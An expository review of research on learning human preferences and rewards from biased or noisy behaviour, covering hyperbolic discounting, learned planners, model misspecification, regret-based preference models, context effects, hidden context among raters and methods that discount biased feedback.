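A simulated person has exactly the values and biases that a programmer gave it, so an experimenter can check a reward learner's inferences against them. Experiments on real people do not allow this, except in laboratory tasks where the experimenter sets the payoffs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people to write down their rewards would not help much, because biases could distort those reports too without the experimenter noticing.

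### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five unknowns: how much they want each outcome, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future (k), how noisy their choices are (β), and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated about time. For each combination of values, a planning program gives the probability of every step the person might take. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a range of values for each unknown, then applies Bayes' rule to the steps it observes.

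The planning program is noisy-rational and discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. A sophisticated agent foresees that at each later choice it will measure delays from that point, and a naive agent does not.

The test cases are gridworlds, maps of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Suppose an agent values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 18, and k is 1 per step. The café is 8 steps away and the nearest doughnut shop is 5 steps away. A second branch of the doughnut shop is 6 steps away, beside the shortest route to the café. At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 10 / 6 = 1.67 and the café is worth 18 / 9 = 2, so the agent sets out for the café. One step from the second branch, the doughnut is worth 10 / 2 = 5 and the café only 18 / 4 = 4.5, so a naive agent goes in for the doughnut.

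Someone with consistent preferences would not take this route, because they would either go to the nearest doughnut shop or walk on to the café. The learner therefore concludes that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, then with these numbers the café must be worth more than 15, or the agent would not have set out for it, and less than 20, or the agent would not have given in.

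A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would foresee the temptation. If a 9-step detour avoids the second branch, the café is still worth 18 / 10 = 1.8 at the start, so the agent takes the detour. In one case that Evans and colleagues examine, however, the longer route passes a closed noodle shop. The agent may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, so the learner has to consider false beliefs as well as temptation when explaining a detour.

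Although the agents were simulated, Evans and colleagues mainly judged the learner by whether its conclusions matched people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations for routes like these. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, 71 people who had not seen any earlier trips wrote their own explanations. The three leading types of explanation for each route were the same for the learner and the participants, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both.

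The third experiment used the three outings described earlier. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants (27 people) thought so. These similar figures are weak evidence that the learner and the participants agreed, because 27 out of 50 is hard to distinguish from an even split. A share of people is also a different quantity from a degree of confidence.

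Agreement with human judges shows that the learner's assumptions about how people err are much like ours, but both could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of inference to attention, estimating what simulated drivers attend to from how they drive in real traffic scenes.

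### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to specify in advance which biases a person might have. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn from people's behaviour how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

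Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network structured like the standard planning method called value iteration. That method calculates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours and repeats this until the values settle. If the rewards are known, the learner adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. Once the network is trained, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the behaviour.

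If the rewards are known for some tasks, the learner trains the network on those tasks and then infers the rewards in the others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve simulated demonstrators. Six had no noise: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner that ignored distant rewards, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would take it. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations from one demonstrator. Each demonstration showed what the demonstrator would do on every square of a random gridworld. For the first method, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with known rewards.

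Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this plan obtained. The table shows their average results separately for demonstrators with and without noise.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
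| Learned planner, some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The learner with neither assumption got the same 2.6% for every demonstrator, so the rewards it inferred were apparently unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 26% but recovered 98.1% of the reward, so a developer choosing between these learners by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with useless rewards.

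### Did approximation cost more than learning gained?

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner has some benefit, but that the neural network's inaccuracy far outweighs it. As evidence, they compare results on the optimal demonstrator, where an exact planning calculation obtained 98.1% of the reward and the learned planner with some known rewards obtained 86.9%.

The full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. With those six, the exact planner beat that learned planner by about 9 percentage points on average. With the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did worse by about 44 points, and it obtained only 8.7% of the reward when the demonstrator's only fault was noise. Over all twelve, the learned planner was ahead by almost 18 points.

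This comparison is also slightly unfair to exact planning, because the exact planner suited the optimal demonstrator and made no adjustment for the others. An exact planner that also estimated how noisy each demonstrator was might have outperformed every method in the table. Shah and colleagues did not test one, so their results cannot show whether the loss from approximation exceeds the gain from learning in general.

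The network that assumed optimality did better than the one that assumed noisy rationality for every demonstrator without noise, and worse for every demonstrator with noise. Someone who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy could have chosen the better assumption each time and averaged 85.7%. The learner with a near-optimal start improved on this by less than a percentage point, so it may have learned little about bias beyond whether there was noise.

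The learner with some known rewards did almost 4 points better on average than one that assumed noisy rationality. Nearly all of the gain came from two demonstrators, the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters. The learner obtained about 99% of the reward from each of them, compared with 77% and 75% under the assumption of noisy rationality. The learner with a near-optimal start obtained only 76% and 77%. This is good evidence that a learner can pick up hyperbolic discounting without anyone describing it, if it has thousands of examples with known rewards.

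### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Later work suggests that the network planner was unnecessary and made the rewards harder to recover. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the same benchmark with a network that takes a demonstrator's behaviour as input and returns the rewards directly. They trained it on 5,000 examples with known rewards and used another 2,000 to decide when to stop training. It recovered nearly all the reward from every kind of demonstrator, and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards on all twelve.

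The approach also works when behaviour is a very poor guide to the goal. In simulations of a robot arm, some demonstrations circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the real target. On a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the target and 1 means staying at it, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored below zero. This demonstrator resembles the negated planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which reliably do the opposite of what they want. Training examples with known rewards show that such a planner acts against its goal, so its behaviour does not mislead the method.

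Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards become as accurate as the behaviour allows. But the proof requires new demonstrations to come from the same kind of behaviour as the training examples. The network also returns only rewards, so its output would not show which errors a person makes.

In harder tasks, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks in situations that the training data did not cover, and robots learned to seek those out. This benchmark also provides thousands of examples with known rewards for each demonstrator, which would be hard to collect from one person.

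### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

We might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan and colleagues show that this is often wrong. They create biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next. P is the probability of reaching it, r is the immediate reward, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count.

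| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Noisy rationality |
| Probabilities P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcome, or the best or worst one | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
| Reward plus future value | Count mainly the most intense moment | Neglect of duration |
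| Discount factor γ | Lower it, stop planning after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Myopia or present bias |

A rational person's behaviour can hide their values. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a person, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option, so their choices don't reveal which of the four values is right. A noisy-rational person with a β of 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively. With enough repeats, a learner could identify the value and gain the full 2 bits of information. Chan and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of possible values.

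The learner in this example has to know β because it cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards using choices alone. The extra information depends on both the bias and an accurate description of it.

Systematic biases can help in a similar way. In one of Chan and colleagues' gridworlds, a rational agent takes the long way round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a closer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the closer reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer that reward's value from the agent's route.

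Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into a lane between two other cars. Each driver placed one of four possible weights on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, so their behavior revealed almost none of the 2 bits needed to identify it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front.

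In small random environments, every type of bias except the one that changed the rewards themselves had some strength at which the learner inferred rewards more accurately than it did from a rational agent. But Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference harder. Their experiments therefore show that biases can help a learner infer rewards, but not whether the biases people actually have help on balance.

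### Worse than no inference

All these gains depend on the learner knowing the bias and its strength. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased agents as noisy-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

For example, suppose a learner starts out thinking that a person is equally likely to prefer the café to the doughnut shop by one unit of reward, or the reverse. The person actually prefers the café but gives in to temptation and chooses the doughnut shop ten times in a row. If the learner assumes noisy rationality with a β of 1, each of these choices multiplies the odds that the person prefers the doughnut shop by 2.7. After ten, the learner gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that the person prefers the café.

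Chan and colleagues penalize a learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. This learner's penalty is 14.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a learner that ignores the person and makes no inference. Assuming a β of 0.1 would cut the penalty to 1.9 bits, which is still worse than making no inference.

The learner does not always need an exact model of the bias. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still made much better inferences than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, was better than ignoring myopia. An experiment that identified roughly how someone errs could therefore help a reward learner even if it measured the size of the error imprecisely. Biechy and colleagues ask whether behaviour can reveal the bias at all, which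 Chan and colleagues take for granted in their simulations.

### How sensitive rewards are to small errors

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one on this question.

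The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to happen by accident.

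Their encouraging result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, the numbers that the learner has to infer. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. The error in the rewards then has a limit:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

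Here c measures the strength of the concavity, and the model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the person's actions are under their own policy than under the model. Hong and colleagues show with an example that the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task.

They also bound the model's error when only the discount factor is wrong, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 80. Even a divergence of 3 would mean that a typical action is about 20 times as probable under the person's own policy as under the model.

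The practical case for optimism therefore depends mostly on their simulations. In three gridworlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held for demonstrators who misjudged the effects of their actions, for myopic ones in the gridworlds, and for some who were still learning Lunar Lander.

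Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and mixed this imitation into a near-optimal model. As they increased the imitation's share, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. The imitation also replaced the real players as the demonstrator, so the final model was identical to the demonstrator. Some improvement was therefore inevitable, and the useful finding is that the error changed without sudden jumps.

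Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to comparing reward functions by the distance between their parameters. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters a lot without changing what the person prefers. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs barely changes the parameters but reverses every preference. They instead compare how two reward functions rank all the possible policies. Their measure is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

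By this measure, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Suppose two walkers can each go straight to a destination or stop halfway. They have the same rewards, except that the second walker gets 90 more for reaching the halfway point and 100 less for the step after it. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 and cancels the gain, so they behave identically.

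A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 infers the same rewards for both walkers because they behave the same way. But with that factor, the changes add up to 90 − 95 = −5, which could make the direct route better for the second walker but not for the first. The learner must then be wrong about at least one of them. If the discount factors were closer together, larger amounts would cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with any error in the discount factor, or in its model of where actions lead, cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

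A wrong β does no such harm if the person is noisy-rational, because it only rescales the rewards. But a learner that assumes no noise can still do badly, like the one that recovered only 8.5% of the reward from Shah and colleagues' noisy but unbiased demonstrator.

These proofs concern the worst case over all possible rewards. Hong and colleagues' simulations had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so a gain in one place could not cancel a loss in another. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true rewards remain among them. Limiting them this way seems realistic for choices between sums of money, where more is better, but is much harder for a system that has to learn what someone wants from life. Whether hyperbolic discounting has the same weakness is an open question.

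### Giving less weight to suspect answers

Horter and colleagues used simulated raters to test their method, which detects suspect comparisons and lowers β for them. The questions were designed to elicit biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. Each comparison paired the best available answer with one that reflected the bias, and by default the raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

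Suppose 75 raters prefer the biased answer to a question and 25 prefer the correct one. If β is the same for everyone, the learner gives the biased answer the higher reward. If β is 1 for the 25, the correct answer gets the higher reward only when β for the 75 is below 1/3, since 75 × 1/3 = 25. So the detector can be imperfect, but it has to treat the two groups very differently. Language models trained with this method chose the unbiased answers more often than those trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

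The method still depends on knowing some of the answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector where it consistently got the direction wrong, and they tuned its sensitivity on questions with known answers. Questions of taste have no known answers, so the detector might mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

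## Choice models fitted to real human feedback

Researchers can check the values a learner infers from real people by telling participants what each outcome is worth, or by comparing the inferred values with a second set of judgments. They often test only how well a model predicts new choices, but one learner in Shah and colleagues' simulations predicted behaviour well and still inferred useless rewards.

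### What people compare

Robots and game-playing programs can learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. The learner usually assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, test a different assumption, that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that wastes less of the reward that was available:

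regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

Here V is the most that can still be earned from a given position.

Participants compared clips of a delivery van moving on a grid of 100 squares. An ordinary move cost $1, a move over brick cost $2, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Reaching the destination earned $50.

Suppose the van starts five ordinary moves from its destination. It can earn at most $46, because four moves cost $1 each and the fifth earns $50. In one clip it drives three squares towards the destination, and in another it drives three squares away. Both clips cost $3, so someone who compares totals has no preference. But the van can still earn $49 after the first clip and only $43 after the second, so the first has a regret of 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 and the second has a regret of 46 − (−3 + 43) = 6. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

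Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 usable answers from 50 people. The total-reward model gave held-out answers a geometric mean probability of 0.54, and the regret model gave them 0.56. Guessing would give 0.50. A third model, with separate weights for the start position, the reward collected and the end position, gave 0.58. Its weights suggest that people counted the end position almost as much as the reward collected but the start position only about half as much, and so tended to favour vans that had started in a good place. That is an error if the question is how well the van drove. Allowing for a fixed rate of random answers did not improve any of the three models.

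These figures come from fairly careful participants. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and dropped the 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules. They also dropped the 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50. Everyone received $5 whatever they answered, so the dollar amounts in the task were instructions rather than real incentives like those in induced-value experiments.

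To separate the two main models, the experimenters included many pairs on which total reward and regret favour different clips. But they fixed the pool in advance and gave each participant a random selection from it, so a participant's answers did not affect which pairs they saw next.

The van's moves involved no luck, so the experiment leaves open whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing $10 or winning a prize, and the alternative pays nothing. Someone who compares outcomes without error will always rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the prize is $9 (a bad gamble) or $11 (a good one). A learner therefore cannot infer from their answers whether to gamble. Someone who compares decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is $11, even if the gamble lost, and the safe option when the prize is $9,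 even if the gamble won.

### Context effects without a change in values

The usual models of feedback also have trouble with decoys, inferior options that change which of two other options people choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) uses an explanation from cognitive science in which a decoy works by giving people information. In this account, people have only a rough impression of what each option is worth to them and rough comparisons of the options' attributes, such as which of two hotels is cheaper. They choose the option with the highest expected value given this information.

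For example, suppose three hotels could each be worth anything from 0 to 1 to a guest, with all values equally likely. The guest notices only that hotel B is better than hotel D. Hotel B now has an expected value of 2/3, because it is the better of two, while hotel A's is still 1/2, so the guest should choose B. Without D for comparison, they would have had no reason to prefer B to A. The guest has made good use of what they know, and what they value in a hotel has not changed.

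To work backwards from such choices, a learner has to consider every impression the person might have had, which takes too much computation. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate the full calculation, and call the result a computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS). In a test with gambles, CRCS ranked the options in the same order as the original model 92% of the time.

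De Peuter and colleagues fitted CRCS to four existing datasets of human choices: hotels described by price and rating, voting districts judged for compactness, hypothetical cars, and rental properties. One rival model lets the weight on each attribute depend on the other options present, with no account of why the weights change. They also tried adding these context-dependent weights to CRCS. The table gives each model's prediction error, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to choices held back from the fitting, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the inferred values agreed with separate rankings of the districts.

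| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties | Agreement with district rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 | 0.162 |
| Context-dependent weights | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 | 0.622 |
| CRCS with context-dependent weights | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 | 0.525 |

Every richer model predicted better than the noisy-rational model on every dataset, but the gains were modest. The best model reduced the error by only 4% even on the property dataset, where the original experimenters had designed the option sets to cover the whole range of context effects.

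### Better predictions and better values

The agreement scores differ much more. They are Kendall correlations, which compare how two rankings order each pair of items. If there are no ties, the noisy-rational model's score of 0.162 means that it ordered 58% of pairs of districts the same way as the people who ranked them. The figure is 64% for the model with context-dependent weights and 81% for CRCS.

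The context-dependent weights predicted choices between districts better than CRCS did, but the values inferred with them agreed far less with the rankings. Adding these weights to CRCS improved its predictions and made its values slightly worse, though the difference in values was not statistically significant. A developer who chose a model by its predictions would therefore have rejected CRCS without the added weights, the model whose values agreed most with the rankings.

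This evidence has some weaknesses. De Peuter and colleagues had to restrain the extra parameters of all three richer models before the inferred values agreed well with the rankings. For CRCS, they used a prior based on their understanding of the model, which may explain part of its lead. The prediction errors come from fits without these restraints, so the two kinds of score describe somewhat different versions of each model. The rankings are themselves human judgments, from small groups who ranked only six sets of districts. If an optical illusion made some districts look more compact to people both when they chose and when they ranked, the inferred values could agree with the rankings and still be wrong.

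The improvement probably comes from how CRCS models people's uncertainty about the options. Decoys cannot explain it, because people saw only two districts at a time.

Knox and colleagues had set the rewards themselves, so they had a firmer standard. Their model with three separate weights predicted people's answers best, but it recovered the rewards no better than the regret model. With about 180 answers or more, both the regret and total reward models led to nearly perfect driving. With between 18 and about 90, the regret model succeeded more often.

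The total-reward model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of questions to help it. With just the first batch of 1,437 answers, it scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same answers.

In the first batch, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves, so adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted answer unchanged. But it turns a cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1, and a van that gains from every move should drive around forever instead of making its delivery. More answers about such pairs would not have fixed this problem, and testing predictions on them could not have revealed it. The second batch included clips that ended early, which show whether an extra move is good or bad.

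The regret model has its own risks, because it assumes that people can recognise good driving and requires the learner to estimate the best result available from each position. In simulations where the learner assumed the wrong model, it did worse when it assumed regret and the answers were based on total reward than when it assumed total reward and the answers were based on regret. A more realistic choice model can therefore do more harm than a crude one when it does not fit the person.

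### Shortcuts that end up in the reward

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn people's shortcuts from their choices. In their model, a person first simplifies each feature of an option, for example by treating any number of dependents as the same, and then adds up the results and compares the totals. They derive this form from four axioms:

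- Swapping the order of two options does not change the probability of choosing either one.
- The probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, and changes smoothly with them.
- For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option against which the person would choose the first with exactly that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

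Cousins and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies all four chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(h(A) − h(B)), where h(A) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + … + h_d(a_d)

Here a₁ to a_d are the features of A, each h is a curve that shows how the person simplifies one feature, and σ is an S-shaped function. A fifth axiom relaxes the fourth, so the curve for one feature can depend on the value of another.

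If σ is the logistic function, this is the noisy-rational model again, with h as the reward. The model can therefore describe a shortcut, but only as part of what the person wants. Someone who gives one dependent the same weight as two may believe that the difference should not matter, or may be saving effort. The curve is the same in both cases, so a system that maximised h would serve the person well in the first case but copy their simplification in the second.

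The axioms also exclude some shortcuts. Suppose three patients need a kidney. Patient A has no dependents, would gain 10 years of life and has waited six years. Patient B has two dependents, would gain 5 years and has waited four. Patient C has one dependent, would gain 15 years and has waited two. Someone who chooses the patient favoured by more features will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. No single score h can produce this cycle, although Cousins and colleagues include a simulated person who uses this rule.

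They tested the model on data from an earlier study in which 55 people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, each giving more than 300 usable answers. In this test, they compared the model with logistic regression, which assumes that each feature counts in proportion to its size.

| Method | First group (15 people) | Second group (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
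| Learned shortcuts | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Learning the shortcuts clearly improved accuracy for simulated people, who used thresholds and other shortcuts by design, but made almost no difference for real people. This does not show that real people avoid shortcuts, because a straight line can predict most choices well even when a person uses a threshold.

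The model correctly predicted 78% of one participant's choices. Its curves suggest that this person cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents, and gave weight to extra years of life only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression correctly predicted 76% of the same person's choices but showed neither pattern. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test how useful such interpretations are. They also ask whether their axioms lead to a model of how people actually decide or how they would like to decide.

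The questions were not well suited to settling this. In the first group, each patient had four features with three possible values each, and the analysis used scenarios that the original experimenters had drawn at random. The most direct test of whether someone treats one dependent and two alike is a pair of patients who differ only in that one has one dependent and the other has two. Fewer than 1% of random pairs are like this, or about three of the roughly 380 questions each person answered.

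In the original study, participants also answered six scenarios many times over ten days. Cousins and colleagues removed these scenarios to keep the sample random. But repeats show how often people change their answers to the same scenario, and this inconsistency limits how accurately any model could predict them. If people gave the same answer only 90% of the time, for example, a model with 90% accuracy would have little room to improve.

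### Disagreement that looks like error

Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each person. Developers of language models usually pool the answers of many raters, which creates another way to mistake values for errors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or a passing mood or bias.

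They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families, but most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it then gains an average of 1.2 units per user. But if each user picks the answer they like better, 80% of the comparisons will favor leaving it out. A noisy-rational learner with a β of 1 will estimate that leaving it out is better by 1.39 units, and will treat the other 20% of answers as mistakes, even though those users also picked the answer that was better for them.

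Disagreement between raters can also look like inconsistency. If three equal groups of raters each held one of the three rankings of orthonormal's toy agent, their pooled data would show the same cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A model fitted as if the data came from one rater might attribute this cycle to a bias, even though each rater is consistent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when the standard method is applied to pooled answers, the learned rewards rank responses by their Borda count, provided raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda count is a score from voting theory, in this case the average probability that a response wins a comparison with another response. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value because a win counts the same however much the rater cares.

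Analysing the comparisons differently can't fix this in general. If the 80% in the example lost ten units and the 20% gained one, every comparison would come out the same, but mentioning the grant would now be a bad idea. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every learning method has cases like this, where even unlimited comparisons lead to the wrong ranking.

They also identify a case in which pooling is mostly harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, the standard method still ranks the responses by average value. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but a bias towards long or confident responses does not, because it affects some responses more than others.

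Their remedy is to learn a range of possible rewards for each response, where a wide range indicates hidden context. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When they combined the two sets without recording which was which, the figure fell to 53%.

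The method correctly detected that something was missing, but the figure does not show what. Careless raters, raters with different values and a bias that affects only some raters would all lower the figure. Repeating questions would help separate noise from disagreement, as with choices13k, but would not distinguish a stable bias from a stable preference.

Developers can act on a wide range of scores for a response without knowing its cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the low end of its range and tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One version scored the harmful answer higher in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for the standard method, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. This caution makes sense when people disagree about harm, but it would also lower a response's score simply because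 people's tastes differ.

### Discounting answers that look biased

In Horter and colleagues' method of lowering β for suspect comparisons, the language model that acts as a judge estimates the probability D that the response a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05. The learner therefore uses answers to comparisons below the threshold and nearly ignores answers to those above it.

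Their questions came from two datasets. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. The researchers constructed the 3:1 majority for the biased answers, and no human raters took part. They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards and measured how often it answered correctly.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
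| None | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Fixed β | About 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a fixed β, the model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Adjusting β prevented this and, on CogBias, produced a model that did better than one with no training. On BRU, the improvement was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions. On CogBias, the share of correct answers fell from 83% when half the labels were biased to 54% when five in six were.

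Lowering β treats a systematic error as random noise. This does not help on its own, as one of Horter and colleagues' tests on BRU shows. When they lowered β for every answer to a question that seemed likely to cause bias, the model was right only 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β, because three quarters of the answers still favoured the biased response and giving them all less weight did not change that. When β depended on the chosen response, the model was right 54.6% of the time, because the learner ignored votes for one response and kept votes for the other.

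The judge therefore largely determines which response wins. For 21 of the biases in CogBias, the judge picked out the more biased response more than 85% of the time, and the trained model's accuracy on these rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four others, where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. The method seems useful only where a language model can already detect the error, because the ratings alone cannot make up for a judge that can't.

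Ignoring biased answers also wastes information. Suppose a learner knows that a bias adds 2 to the log odds of choosing the tempting response, and that 75% of raters choose it. The log odds of their choices are 1.1, so without the bias they would be −0.9, and only 29% would choose it. The learner could infer from the biased answers that raters really prefer the other response. But it would need to know the size of the bias as well as its direction, and a judge that only flags suspicious answers does not measure the size.

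### Errors that raters share

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the problems it wants researchers to work on. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that someone could in theory determine how good an AI system's outputs are, and that the system has more knowledge of the task than the people rating its outputs. It suggests testing whether feedback improves when developers give more weight to confident answers, combine several raters' answers, let raters discuss their views, or give them more time or AI assistants.

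Some of these ideas work better against noise than against bias. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of picking the worse output, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias raises that chance to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Weighting answers by confidence would help only if people feel less sure when the bias affects them. Discussion could correct an error or spread it.

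AISI's assumption that outputs have a knowable quality makes raters' errors easier to study, because researchers can compare ratings with the right answer. A learner could measure a rater's errors on questions that have right answers and then allow for them on questions of taste, if the same errors occur in both.

None of the problems on AISI's list involves choosing questions that would distinguish between kinds of rater error. The closest is whether people who can question an AI system choose the most informative questions. Among the studies of real feedback, only the one by Knox and colleagues chose questions to tell rival models apart, and its selection of pairs concerned what people compare, not how they err. None of the studies adapted its questions to a person's earlier answers.

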